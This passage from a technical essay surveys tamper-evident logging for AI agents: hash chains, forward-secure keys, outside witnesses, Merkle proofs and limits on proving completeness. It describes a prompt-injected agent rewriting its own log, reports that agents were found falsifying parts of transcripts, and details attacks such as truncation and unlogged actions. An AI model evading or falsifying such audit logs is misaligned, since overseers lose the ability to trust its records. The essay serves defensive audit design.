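Mahaboob Ali and colleagues accept that this applies to their release, in which one administrator controls both the log and the verifier. They say the chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by unprivileged users, but not a rewrite by a privileged user. *aiAuthZ* has the same limit, as does *TRW* (2026), which keeps the records behind automated dispatch decisions. *TRW*'s deployment plan includes an outside copy of the chain's head, but the current test version does not enforce this.

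Adding a secret key to the links narrows the gap. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, do this in LoopHarness, a safety layer for agents that work unattended through many rounds. Each entry in the agent's stored memory has a tag

hⱼ = HMACₖ(j ‖ eⱼ ‖ hⱼ₋₁),

where HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function and k is the harness's key. Someone who can write to the store but does not have k cannot recompute the tags. Since every prefix still has valid tags, Wu and colleagues add periodic checkpoints that authenticate the length of the log along with its digest. An attacker could still cut off whatever came after the latest checkpoint. And the key stays with the harness, so the scheme protects the log from a hijacked agent but not from the operator.

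### Keys that change after every entry

A fixed key also lets an attacker who takes over the harness's machine during the session find the key in memory and rewrite the log from the beginning. Forward security limits the damage by having the machine use a different key for each entry and erase the old ones. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied it to access logs in work dating from 1998.

In Schneier and Kelsey's version, the machine shares a starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry j, the machine uses the current key Aⱼ to tag the link ℓⱼ with Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, ℓⱼ). It then computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁, as a digest of Aⱼ with a fixed label, and overwrites Aⱼ. Nobody can feasibly recover Aⱼ from Aⱼ₊₁, because that would require working back from a digest to an unknown input. The trusted computer still has the starting key and can derive all the others.

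Suppose hidden instructions in the tenant's complaint cause the agent to take over the machine after entry 3. The only key left is A₄, so the agent can rewrite entry 2 and recompute the links, but it cannot make tags that match the new ℓ₂ and ℓ₃. If the agent had taken over after entry 3 was written but before A₃ was erased, it could also have rewritten entry 3 and made a matching tag.

The attacker controls every entry from entry 4 onwards, because A₄ can be used to derive A₅ and all the later keys. They can log an invented email with a valid tag. Schneier and Kelsey add that a clever attacker might log a fake break-in hours after the real one, so the log cannot reliably show when the takeover happened. The machine could recover if it regularly received fresh keys from a trusted server or secure hardware, but not if it only derives each new key from the previous one.

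Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two attacks on this design. In one, called truncation, an intruder deletes the last few entries before the break-in, which are the natural target, and the tags on the remaining entries stay valid. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted computer to notice the deletion at its next contact with the machine. Ma and Tsudik reply that it cannot unless it knows how many entries there should be.

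If the attacker deletes entries 2 and 3, the next entry will need the key A₂, which no longer exists. The attacker therefore cannot continue the log from that point or add the closing record that Schneier and Kelsey require. The shortened log can pass only as one that stopped abruptly. A verifier who rejects every log without a closing record will catch it, but will also reject logs from uncompromised machines that crashed.

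The other attack exploits a shortcut in checking the log. Schneier and Kelsey held that a correct tag on the last link authenticates all the earlier entries, so someone checking a log before the trusted computer has a full copy would send it only the last link and tag. An attacker who takes over after entry 3 can alter entry 2, recompute the links, and use A₄ and A₅ to tag links 4 and 5 correctly. Z₅ is then valid even though Z₂ and Z₃ are not, and the trusted computer approves a false log. It would detect the alteration later if it checked every tag, as the verifier of a forward-secure log always should.

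*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key signatures, so a verifier can check the log without asking the trusted computer. That removes the second problem, but Ma and Tsudik note that an attacker can still cut entries off the end of the log undetected. To prevent this, they fold each new tag into a single running tag and erase the separate ones. An attacker who finds the running tag for three entries cannot extract the tag for the first two, so a shortened log has no valid tag. However, the verifier can't check one entry without checking them all, and can't tell from a failed check where the problem is.

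All these schemes depend on the machine erasing its old keys. The association sets up the machine and could copy the starting key, and no tenant could prove that it had. Evolving keys therefore protect the earlier part of a session from an intruder or a hijacked agent, but not from the operator. The outside seal protects a finished session from all three.

### The order of logging and the order of effects

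Keita and Homan's order guarantee covers only an entry's position in the chain, which shows when the harness logged the action relative to the others. The harness logs each action before letting it take effect, and some effects take longer than others. Suppose the log has the association's email at place 4 and the deletion of the draft at place 5. If the mail server holds the email in a queue for ten minutes while the draft disappears at once, the deletion takes effect first.

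Other systems log at other moments. *aiAuthZ* adds each decision to the chain before it returns an answer, so its log shows the order of the decisions. The agent's software might then carry out two permitted calls in the opposite order, or carry out only one. LoopHarness stores an outcome after the action takes effect, once it has reviewed and accepted the outcome. Two logs of the same session could therefore list the actions in different orders and both be correct.

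Recording two entries per action makes the order of actions clearer. *TRW* records a proposal to reassign a vehicle or other asset separately from the commitment to do it, and Sharif's format has one entry for a call and another for the response. If the response to one call is logged before the start of another, the first had finished, as far as the harness could detect, before the second began. If the entries for the two calls overlap, the log does not show which took effect first.

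The tenant's complaint depends on whether the agent had the records of the earlier visits when it wrote to her. An entry made before the search ran cannot contain the results. The log needs a second entry, which contains a digest of the results and comes before the email, to show that the harness had received them by then.

The chain also doesn't show when the harness wrote each entry, because the time in an entry comes from the harness's own clock. If the genesis contains an unpredictable value, such as a random session identifier, nobody could have computed ℓ₁ before the server issued that value. Every entry must also have existed by the time the server signed the final link. Between those two moments, the harness could have written the entries as the actions happened or all at once in the last second, in whatever order the operator preferred. The seal prevents anyone from changing the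 order afterwards.

### Several agents at once

Suppose the association also has a rent assistant, and the repairs assistant now starts two sub-agents, R1 and R2, to do some of its work. All four log to one chain.

| Place | Top-level agent | Acting agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairs assistant | Repairs assistant | Starts R1 |
| 2 | Repairs assistant | Repairs assistant | Starts R2 |
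| 3 | Repairs assistant | R1 | Searches the repairs database |
| 4 | Rent assistant | Rent assistant | Reads a rent account |
| 5 | Repairs assistant | R2 | Checks the engineer's calendar |
| 6 | Repairs assistant | Repairs assistant | Sends the email |

A sub-agent cannot act before it exists, so action 1 came before action 3, and action 2 before action 5. The repairs assistant does one thing at a time, so actions 1, 2 and 6 happened in that order. Nothing else in the table fixes an order, so the actions have a partial order, in which only some pairs have a definite sequence. The harness could have written the six entries in 48 different sequences without contradicting that order.

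Keita and Homan say that concurrent actions form a partial order, but the construction in their appendix links all entries in a single chain. The harness therefore has to put entries 3, 4 and 5 in some order, usually the order they arrived in. Once the server has sealed the chain, swapping entries 3 and 5 would make verification fail, even though neither action came first. A verifier should not treat the positions of concurrent entries as evidence of which agent acted earlier.

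The table also does not show that the search finished before the email was sent. The repairs assistant may have started R1 and then written to the tenant without waiting for an answer. An entry for R1's message back to the repairs assistant would show which came first, if the designation covers messages between agents.

*HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing how a person's authority passes from one agent to another, records the order of steps separately from their origin. Steps must be numbered consecutively, and each also records the number of the step that led to it. A reader can then tell which agent handed over the task without inferring it from the order.

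Keita and Homan get the same information from the labels on the entries. Each top-level agent is the root of a tree, with its sub-agents below it, their sub-agents below them, and so on. Several trees make a forest. In this example, the repairs assistant is the root of one tree, with R1 and R2 beneath it, and the rent assistant is a tree by itself.

The links cover the labels, so they expose later changes to the forest as well as to the actions. If the association changed the log to blame R2 for the database search, verification would fail at place 3. To move R1 into the rent assistant's tree, it would have to change the entry that started R1, and verification would fail at place 1. If it also recomputed the links, verification would fail at the seal, as with the single agent. If the harness recorded a wrong label at the start, the sealed log would still contain it.

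Agents that belong to different organisations will usually have separate logs, and an entry's position in one log doesn't show whether it came before or after an entry in another. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines exchange their current links, and each records the other's link in its own log. If a contractor's agent logs the association's ℓ₃, then the association's first three entries existed before that point in the contractor's log. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a design for communication between people's personal agents, has each side countersign the other's latest link whenever they compare records. Each exchange shows that the entries up to a link in one log existed before later entries in the other, and neither side can then change its earlier entries without contradicting a link that the other side holds.

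## Giving the head hash to an outside witness

Keita and Homan's server signs only the opening record and the final link. The housing association can recompute the chain at will until the final link is signed, or indefinitely if the log has no seal. A copy of the unsealed chain would show the tenant only that the association's files agree with each other.

An outside witness gives the person checking the log something to compare it with. While the agent works, the harness regularly sends the witness the number of entries so far and the head hash, which is called anchoring. The witness stores both with the time they arrived and never sees the entries.

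Suppose the witness holds the pair (5, ℓ₅) for the boiler complaint. If the association later produces only three entries, the count shows that two are missing. If it produces five but has changed entry 2 and recomputed the links, the fifth link will not match ℓ₅. If the log has grown to eight entries, the verifier compares the fifth link with ℓ₅. The last three entries have no protection until the next anchor.

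*halo-record*, an open-source package that logs agents' actions, works this way. Its witness can be a file on the operator's own machine, which may help the operator notice an intruder's edits but proves nothing to a customer. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that the developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by running a hosted witness. He therefore has a commercial interest in the argument for outside witnesses, though the argument is sound regardless of who sells the service.

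The package's documentation goes too far in saying that the witness proves "completeness". A witness exposes the removal of entries it has already counted. If the harness never logged the database search, it would report four entries, and the witness would store that number without detecting the omission.

### Entries the operator can still rewrite

The guarantee starts when the witness receives the hash. If an agent takes *r* actions a second and the harness anchors every *T* seconds, up to *r* × *T* entries have no outside protection. At five actions a second and one anchor a minute, that is 5 × 60 = 300 entries. A ten-second delay in reaching the witness would expose another 50.

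A minute matters more if a hijacked agent wants to change the log than if the association does. The tenant will probably complain hours or days after the email, too late for the association to adjust the entries to suit its answer. A hijacked agent doesn't have to wait for a complaint, and software can rewrite 300 entries in a fraction of a second.

Some systems anchor after a fixed number of entries instead of a fixed time. This suits a busy agent better than a quiet one. With batches of 100 entries, the repairs assistant would need twenty sessions like the boiler complaint to fill one batch, which could take weeks. A harness can avoid this delay by anchoring when it reaches either a set number of entries or a time limit, and again when the session closes.

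An operator may also skip anchors on purpose. The parties can make this visible by agreeing that the harness will contact the witness every minute, even when the count has not changed. A two-hour gap on the afternoon of the email would then stand out. A network failure might have caused it, but the verifier would know that the association had up to two hours to rewrite the entries made during the gap.

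### What a timestamp proves about time

A timestamping authority is a service that signs digests together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual protocol. The authority receives a digest, checks only its type and length, and returns a signed token containing the digest, the time and a unique serial number. The token shows that the data existed no later than that time.

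The data may be much older than the token. The association could compute ℓ₅ on Monday and request the token on Friday. It could also obtain genuine tokens for two versions of the session, one with the database search and one without, and later produce whichever suited it. The authority could not be expected to notice, because it sees only two unrelated digests, and the protocol forbids it from naming the requester in a token. A witness that files each count and link under a session identifier would have two different links for the same place in the session.

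A token can also include the accuracy of its time. A time of 14:03:00, accurate to one second, means the authority made the token between 14:02:59 and 14:03:01. With that accuracy, a reader can tell which of two tokens was made first only if their times are more than two seconds apart, unless the authority guarantees that the times on its tokens always match the order in which it made them.

Anyone who steals the authority's key can backdate tokens. Adams and colleagues therefore say nobody can trust any token signed with a stolen key, including those made before the theft. The authority's record of its tokens may help separate genuine tokens from forgeries. Another remedy is to get a second token from a different authority at the start.

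Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps depend less on a key, because a forger would have to fit a false certificate between two that other customers may already hold. To check for this, the verifier needs a later certificate or a published hash. The links show the order in which certificates were issued, but not the exact times. If the service published a hash once a week, an outsider who distrusted its clock could date a certificate only to within a week.

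None of this shows that a log was made *no earlier* than a given moment. To show that, the log must include an unpredictable value, like the random session identifier in the genesis. The witness can supply more of these during the session by returning a new random number each time it receives a head hash. Suppose the witness issues a number at 14:02:00, the harness puts it in entry 4, and the witness receives ℓ₅ at 14:03:00. Nobody could have computed ℓ₄ or ℓ₅ before 14:02:00, and both existed by 14:03:00. A timestamp token would also work, because only the authority could have made its signature.

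These limits apply to the links, not the actions. The harness could have sent the email at 13:00 and logged it an hour late, and the log would still pass both checks.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

The tenant may want to check only the entry for her email. With a hash chain, she would need that entry and every later one up to the anchored head. To check the first of a million entries, she would need the whole log.

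A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then pairs of the results, until a single digest remains, called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, also known as RFC 9162, give the exact rules. The software puts a 0 byte in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of each pair of digests, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry. For the association's five entries, the tree is

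hⱼ = Hash(0 ‖ eⱼ) for each entry,

p = Hash(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂),

q = Hash(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄),

s = Hash(1 ‖ p ‖ q),

R₅ = Hash(1 ‖ s ‖ h₅).

The witness stores the root R₅ and the count, just as it would store a head hash. To prove that the email entry is in the log, the association gives the tenant e₄ and an inclusion proof, which consists of the digests h₃, p and h₅. She hashes e₄ to get h₄, combines it with h₃ to get q, combines q with p to get s, and combines s with h₅ to get the root. If the result matches the witness's copy of R₅, she knows that entry 4 was in the log when the association anchored it, without having seen the other four entries.

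Each digest in the proof takes her up one level, and each level can double the number of entries covered. A proof for a log of *n* entries therefore needs at most log₂ *n* digests, rounded up. For a million entries that is 20, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so the proof is at most 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the witness holds the root of the first three entries, R₃ = Hash(1 ‖ p ‖ h₃). When the harness sends R₅, it also sends h₃, h₄, p and h₅. The witness uses p and h₃ to recompute R₃, and all four digests to recompute R₅. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both trees. If the association had changed entry 2 after the witness received R₃, p would be different, and the association could not match both roots without finding a hash collision.

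A consistency proof needs at most one more digest than the maximum for an inclusion proof, so 21 digests, or 672 bytes, are enough for a million entries. With a simple chain, the witness would need every entry since the last anchor to make the same check. Crosby and Wallach proposed essentially this structure in 2009 and called it a "history tree". The design by Laurie and colleagues differs only in how it handles trees whose number of entries is not a power of two.

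### One log with two histories

A transparency log is a public service that keeps a Merkle tree and only adds to it. Certificate Transparency uses such logs for website certificates, so a website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, so an operator could submit head hashes from its agents. The log returns a signed, timestamped receipt for each submission it accepts. Anyone with the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence of misconduct by the log.

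A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing the tenant one that contains the genuine ℓ₅ and the regulator another that contains a link from an altered session. Each tree would grow consistently, and each reader would receive valid proofs. The protocol in RFC 9162 does not prevent this, so the document tells readers to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The two readers could discover the deception by comparing roots. But as *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out, contact between readers is hard to arrange and does not scale. The paper proposes having witnesses sign the log's roots. Each witness remembers the latest root it signed and signs a new one only if a consistency proof connects the two. Readers reject any root without enough signatures.

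Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the log to show readers conflicting histories. Suppose there are *N* witnesses and readers require *q* signatures on each root. Two conflicting roots would need 2*q* signatures between them, so at least 2*q* − *N* witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses, the log would need three dishonest witnesses if readers required four signatures, but only one if they required three. However, if readers require four, the log cannot issue an acceptable root when two witnesses are offline.

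This arrangement prevents conflicting histories, whereas comparing roots afterwards can only detect them. The protocol in *Think Global, Act Local* also doesn't require witnesses to contact each other, and it keeps their computing and storage needs low so that witnesses are easier to recruit. The witnesses need to be independent, because five run by the association's contractors would offer little more protection than one.

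Witnesses can check more than consistency. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) recommends that they refuse a record whose timestamp differs from their own clocks by minutes or hours. For a hash-chained log, they can also check that the sequence number has increased and that the record contains the correct hash of the previous record.

### The trust each witness requires

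A public blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers, and anyone can add a record to it for a fee. No single company needs to vouch for the record, but the verifier must trust that the network will keep running and will not reverse old entries. The verifier must also know which account belongs to the operator.

A customer or auditor can store the hashes. The operator should sign each count and link it sends, so that the recipient can prove where they came from. The association could print ℓ₃ in its email to the tenant, giving her a link that covers the first three entries, including the database search, without her having to ask for it. If the association had signed the email, it could not claim that she had invented the link.

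| Witness | What the verifier must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | It will timestamp several versions of the same session |
| Linked timestamps | The hash function and a later certificate or published hash | The time may be imprecise, and several versions are still possible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough co-signing witnesses | Without co-signing, readers may see different histories |
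| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation and the permanence of its records | Fees, delays and the need to identify the operator's account |
| Customer or auditor | The recipient's independence and record-keeping | The recipient may lose the hashes or side with the operator |

An operator can also use more than one witness. Each extra message is tiny, and a verifier who checks every copy will be misled only if all the witnesses fail.

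### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that anchors agent logs to a blockchain. Each entry covers the action the model proposed, what ran and what changed, along with any policy check or human approval. The recorder chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100. If M_t is the root for batch *t*, it then computes

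R_t = Hash(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

and sends R_t to a small program on the blockchain. The program stores it with a digest of the previous value, the sender's account, the batch number and the time. The entries themselves stay with the operator. Since each value depends on the previous one, the verifier can tell if an entire batch is missing. If one account submits two values for the same batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

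The prototype's own developers measured its performance on a single computer with mostly synthetic data. Each entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log, so the prototype added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry. Every hundredth entry takes about 30 milliseconds, because the software must also build a tree and sign a blockchain transaction. Neither delay would matter much to an agent whose tool calls involve a network or a disk.

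The fee depends heavily on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation needed for 100 anchors on a test network but assumed the prices per unit of computation. At those prices, anchoring once a minute would cost an agent's operator about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network and about $9,900 on Ethereum.

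Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten places. The full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering. Of the five versions tested, it was the only one with an outside witness and the only one to detect a second, conflicting history. The test supports using a witness, but it does not show that a blockchain works better than a timestamping authority or a transparency log, which they acknowledge they did not test.

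They argue for a blockchain to handle disputes between organisations that never agreed on a witness. The verifier still has to know which account and program to check, and the design relies on the operator to publish these details. If the association named its account only after the tenant complained, it could have kept two accounts with different histories and named the one that suited it. The parties would need to agree on the account in advance, although that is easier than agreeing on a witness. They would also need to arrange access to the entries, because the blockchain holds only digests and the association could withhold the entries themselves.

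### *NovaFabric* and the "Black Box" proposal

*NovaFabric* signs the record of a whole run, obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp for it, and adds it to a Merkle log whose roots independent witnesses co-sign. A verifier who has an earlier root can detect that someone deleted an entire run, provided that the run entered the log. But because the timestamp covers a completed run, the record of a week-long run could remain open to rewriting for a week. Agent Flight Recorder anchors batches while the agent is still working.

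*NovaFabric*'s results also come from its developer. Verification caught all three kinds of tampering tested: a changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp. The record of a run averaged 76 kilobytes. The paper does not report how long sealing takes, and it describes the co-signing as experimental. As with any signed log, whoever holds the key can still sign a false record.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a blockchain-anchored recorder inspired by the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It is a position paper with no performance or security tests. Its most practical suggestion is to vary the anchoring with the risk, so that an approval or data transfer might be anchored immediately while routine messages wait for a batch. This would shorten the time in which someone could undetectably rewrite the entries where a rewrite would do most harm, without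 requiring a fee for every message.

Brömme also warns against inferring the order of actions from the order of anchors. When several agents submit hashes at once, fees and network delays can determine which hash the blockchain records first. The design therefore needs a separate component that numbers and links the events before anchoring them.

### False entries with genuine anchors

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. If an agent edits a transcript after the harness has anchored it, the transcript will no longer match the digest, but false text that the agent supplies before the harness computes the digest will match. Brömme describes a similar case, in which a compromised system suppresses the real message and anchors a harmless substitute.

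The witness receives only a digest, so it cannot tell whether an entry is true. Suppose the association's harness records that the database search found no earlier visits, when it found two. The witness will store the resulting head hash, the timestamp will be accurate, and every Merkle proof will pass. If the association later discovers the mistake, it can add a correction, but because the head hash is anchored, replacing the original entry would make verification fail.

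## Finding out whether every action was logged

An investigator can compare a false entry with other evidence, but an action with no entry leaves nothing in the log to compare. Suppose that in the boiler session the repairs assistant took the five logged actions and also sent a second email, which gave the tenant's phone number to a heating contractor. If the harness wrote no entry for that email, the five entries, their links, the seal and the witness's copy of (5, ℓ₅) are exactly what they would have been if the assistant had never sent the email.

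### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves this observation in a model where the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action but never records one that did not happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions.

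A *rule* reads certain records and returns a verdict on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

By Lemma 1, if a claim is true in one world and false in another, a sound rule that receives the same records in both must return "undecidable" in both. Because the rule has the same input, it returns the same verdict in each world. That verdict can't be "supported", because the claim is false in one world, or "contradicted", because it is true in the other.

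Suppose the association's log has five entries, and the claim to check is that it has an entry for every designated action. The agent may have taken five such actions, or it may have taken six, one of which was not logged. The log, the seal and the witness's copy are the same in both cases, so a sound rule that uses only these must return "undecidable" in both, even though the log is complete in the first. An honest association therefore cannot prove that its log is complete by producing it.

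Zhao's own corollaries concern a slightly different claim, that every action in a period complied with a policy. For example, the association's policy might forbid giving phone numbers to outside firms. Corollary 1 assumes that a violating action could be added to any world without changing the independent records that the rule uses. Under that assumption, a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, adding a violating action that the audited party leaves out would make it false without changing the records, so Lemma 1 applies.

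Corollary 3 shows that, under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the entries that the audited party submits cannot justify a finding of "supported". An omitted action changes neither the entries nor the checkpoint, so both still verify. A longer digest or a sixth witness would not help, because no entry has been altered.

### What would escape the result

Some of the assumptions are generous to the operator. One is that the audited party never invents an action, which is an idealisation, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. Without this assumption, the log could still be incomplete, because a party that can invent entries can also leave others out. The case against an operator would also be weaker, because an entry in the agent's own log would no longer prove that a violation took place.

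The accurate independent writer is also an idealisation. A real mail gateway can lose records, so the lack of a record of a second email is weak evidence that none was sent.

The result also concerns certainty, because a sound rule must never be wrong. A financial auditor works with samples and accepts some risk of error, but Zhao does not consider sampling. An auditor who has reason to think the association honest may reasonably trust its log more than the lemma supports, but the extra trust comes from what the auditor knows about the association, not from the valid signatures.

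A log can sometimes show that it is incomplete. If the draft quotes two earlier repair visits but the log contains no database search, the agent got the information somewhere, and a missing entry is one explanation. However, the entries alone can't prove that the log is complete.

The result depends most on the assumption that the audited party can leave an action out. The two ways around it are to find an independent record that the missing action would have changed, or to build the system so that a designated action cannot take effect without a log entry. Zhao's corollaries give only necessary conditions. As an example of what else would be needed, Zhao gives a gateway that no action can bypass.

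### An entry before every effect

Keita and Homan call this second approach completeness by construction. For the email to the tenant, it would work like this:

1. The model requests the email, and the harness passes the request to the recorder.
2. The recorder checks whether the designation D covers the request.
3. If it does, the recorder writes an entry, computes the link and stores both.
4. Once the storage has confirmed the write, the recorder releases the request to the mail tool.

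If the recorder sits on the only path from the agent to the mail server, every email the agent sent must have an entry. In symbols,

D(x) = 1 and x took effect ⇒ the log contains an entry for x.

Many recorders do not guarantee that every action was logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of Agent Flight Recorder, which protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do. A reader cannot tell from the log alone whether someone suppressed an event within a batch.

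The recorder also needs a policy for when it cannot write a record, for example because the disk is full. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) distinguishes between a fail-closed policy, under which the action does not run, and a fail-open policy, under which it runs without a record. Failing open keeps the agent working but leaves the log incomplete when something has already gone wrong. An association that wants a complete log has to accept that a full disk will stop its repairs assistant.

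Under any policy, a recorder that every action must pass through can produce the same log entries as one that sees only half the traffic. Building a system so that every action is logged therefore helps a verifier only if they have separate evidence showing how the system was built and that it ran the session unmodified.

### A crash between the entry and the email

The log and the mail server are separate systems, and nothing updates both in a single step. A crash can always fall between them.

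| Order | Moment of the crash | Log after the crash | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log first | After the entry, before sending | Entry, no result | Not sent |
| Log first | After sending, before the result is logged | Entry, no result | Sent |
| Act first | Before sending | No entry | Not sent |
| Act first | After sending, before the entry | No entry | Sent |

With either order, the two crashes leave identical logs even though different things happened, so Lemma 1 applies here as well. Acting first risks the worse error, because it can leave an effect without an entry, and an auditor would have no reason to investigate it. Logging first can leave an entry without an effect, which an auditor can investigate.

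*Atomix* (2026), which treats agents' tool calls as transactions, includes a test of these windows. Its developers killed the process 50 times at each of four points. The effect was missing all 50 times when they killed it between the pending entry and the effect, and present all 50 times when they killed it between the effect and the committed mark. Both crashes leave a pending entry with no committed mark, so that entry alone does not show whether the effect happened. The test covered one process with a SQLite database, so it does not show how a remote mail server would behave.

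A recorder may also count an entry as stored before it reaches the disk. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes Crewroom, a desktop harness that logs each call with side effects before the tool starts. Crewroom counts an entry as written once it has handed the entry to the operating system. The entry then survives if the harness crashes, but a power cut can erase it before it reaches the disk, and the tool may already have acted, for example by sending an email. A recorder can prevent this by waiting for the disk to confirm each write, though this makes it slower.

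After a restart, the software has to decide what to write about the unfinished email. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a runtime for long-lived agents, separates three cases:

- If no intent was stored, no action with an effect began through the protected operation.
- If an intent was stored and the runtime can certify that the request never left, it abandons the intent.
- If the request may have left, the outcome is unknown.

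Under Zhang's rules, a timeout, a missing response or a dead process never counts as evidence that the action did not happen. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) applies the same caution to error messages, because a web service can return an error after it has done what the agent asked. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, requires authenticated evidence from the target before it changes an outcome from unknown to committed.

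Each attempt at an action needs its own log entry, because a retry can repeat an action that already succeeded. *Nexus* (2026) reports a test in which the experimenters crashed an agent after an outside service had committed an effect but before the agent had recorded it. Nothing further happened while the system paused on the unknown result, but when the caller asked for a retry, the retries produced six duplicate effects. If an agent resends an email this way and both attempts share one entry, the log will show one email where the tenant received two.

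### Separate entries for intent and outcome

Keita and Homan's definition requires each entry to bind an action's outputs as well as its inputs, but an entry committed before the database search cannot contain the search's results.

The recorder therefore needs a pair of entries. If action *k* has agent αₖ, inputs ιₖ and outputs ωₖ, the pair is

aₖ = (k, αₖ, Hash(ιₖ)), committed before the recorder releases the action, and

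bₖ = (k, Hash(ωₖ)), committed before the agent sees the result.

The shared number *k* links the outcome to the intent, and both entries go into the chain. The timing of bₖ matters as much as that of aₖ, because if the agent saw the two repair visits before the recorder stored them, a crash could leave a reply to the tenant that relied on results missing from the log. Crewroom also writes each result before showing it. Joshi's rule about logging a call before it starts covers only calls with side effects, so the association would have to extend it to file reads and database searches.

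Sato's draft on the IETF website explicitly pairs each intention with a result. Before each step, the agent submits a structured declaration of what it intends to do and why, and a component that governs the agent logs this declaration before the action runs. Later entries record the result. According to the draft, nobody can make up an intention afterwards in a system that conforms to it. The log in such a system does show that the declaration came before the action, but an agent can still give a false reason in advance.

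If the log records an intent to send the email but no outcome, a verifier should count the email as neither sent nor unsent until another record settles it. An outcome entry can also be wrong. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom three times. Each time, the harness immediately gave the result as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. A log that relied on that result would wrongly show the command as unfinished, and its chain would still verify.

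### What K-Veritas establishes

Keita and Homan's system, K-Veritas, records scientific experiments and also has a mode for agent sessions. In that mode, the recorder is a hook at the point where each agent calls its tools. Keita and Homan conclude that the guarantee is exactly as broad as D and "admits no unlogged designated action".

The hook's position supports only the conclusion that every designated action *passing through the hook* gets an entry. Proving that the log is complete also requires showing that the agent has no path around the hook, which Keita and Homan assert but do not demonstrate. Their outside server cannot establish this either, because it receives only digests and would sign the log whether the hook covered all of the agent's actions or only half of them.

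In Keita and Homan's threat model for experiments, K-Veritas reports every run under its observer to the server, including failed ones, so that a researcher cannot secretly keep only the best. They concede that this leaves out runs performed entirely outside the observer. A log of an agent's actions can likewise miss actions taken outside the logging system.

They also concede that a compromised operating system can feed false information to any software running on it, and that dishonest firmware is even harder to guard against. They argue that cheating still becomes harder, because a researcher who once needed only a text editor would now have to run a real computation or compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system. This argument is reasonable for casual research fraud but weaker for agents, because the operator often administers the machine, and agent nonrepudiation is supposed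 to hold against the operator.

Keita and Homan report no test of the agent recorder, such as crashing it, counting missing actions or comparing its entries with another account of the session. The three sealed records they present in detail all come from experiments. The claim that the recorder logs every action might well hold for a tightly confined agent, but for now it rests on a description of the design.

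### How much one entry covers

Even a recorder that misses nothing logs only the actions that the designation covers. Suppose the repairs assistant runs a clean-up script that deletes forty old drafts and emails two engineers. If the designation is "every tool call", this is one action, and one entry makes the log complete. But the association's designation covers every deletion and every outgoing message, so the same script performs at least 42 designated actions. A hook that receives only the request to run the script would log none of them individually.

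Remote services raise the same problem. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight in a single step, while the provider carries out a series of operations of unknown depth.

A digest of the script would let a verifier check what the script was written to do, if the association kept the file. It would not show which forty drafts were in the folder that day. Nian and colleagues propose two separate measures. Action coverage rate measures whether the relevant actions appear in the record, and record fidelity measures whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. The script's single entry would score badly on fidelity, but well on coverage if the auditor counted tool calls.

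The recorder must also be able to apply the designation before the action runs. It can easily detect a call to the email tool, but deciding whether an email discloses personal data takes judgement. Logging every message is therefore safer than logging only those that contain personal data, because the recorder could misclassify some.

Tool calls are easy to intercept, but an auditor may learn little about their effects from a list of them. A log of deletions and messages is closer to what the auditor wants to know, but the operator then has to record deletions in the file system and messages at the mail server. For each of these places, the operator needs separate evidence that no deletion or message bypasses the recorder.

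Designers differ on which actions the log must cover. Agent libOS stores an intent before it contacts any outside provider, with one stated exception, a read-only check of a code repository that runs before the intent is stored. That exception would violate a rule that every file read must be logged first. Zhang's threat model also excludes direct access through the host machine, so the guarantee covers only operations that go through the runtime.

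### Numbered channels in *HANSARD*

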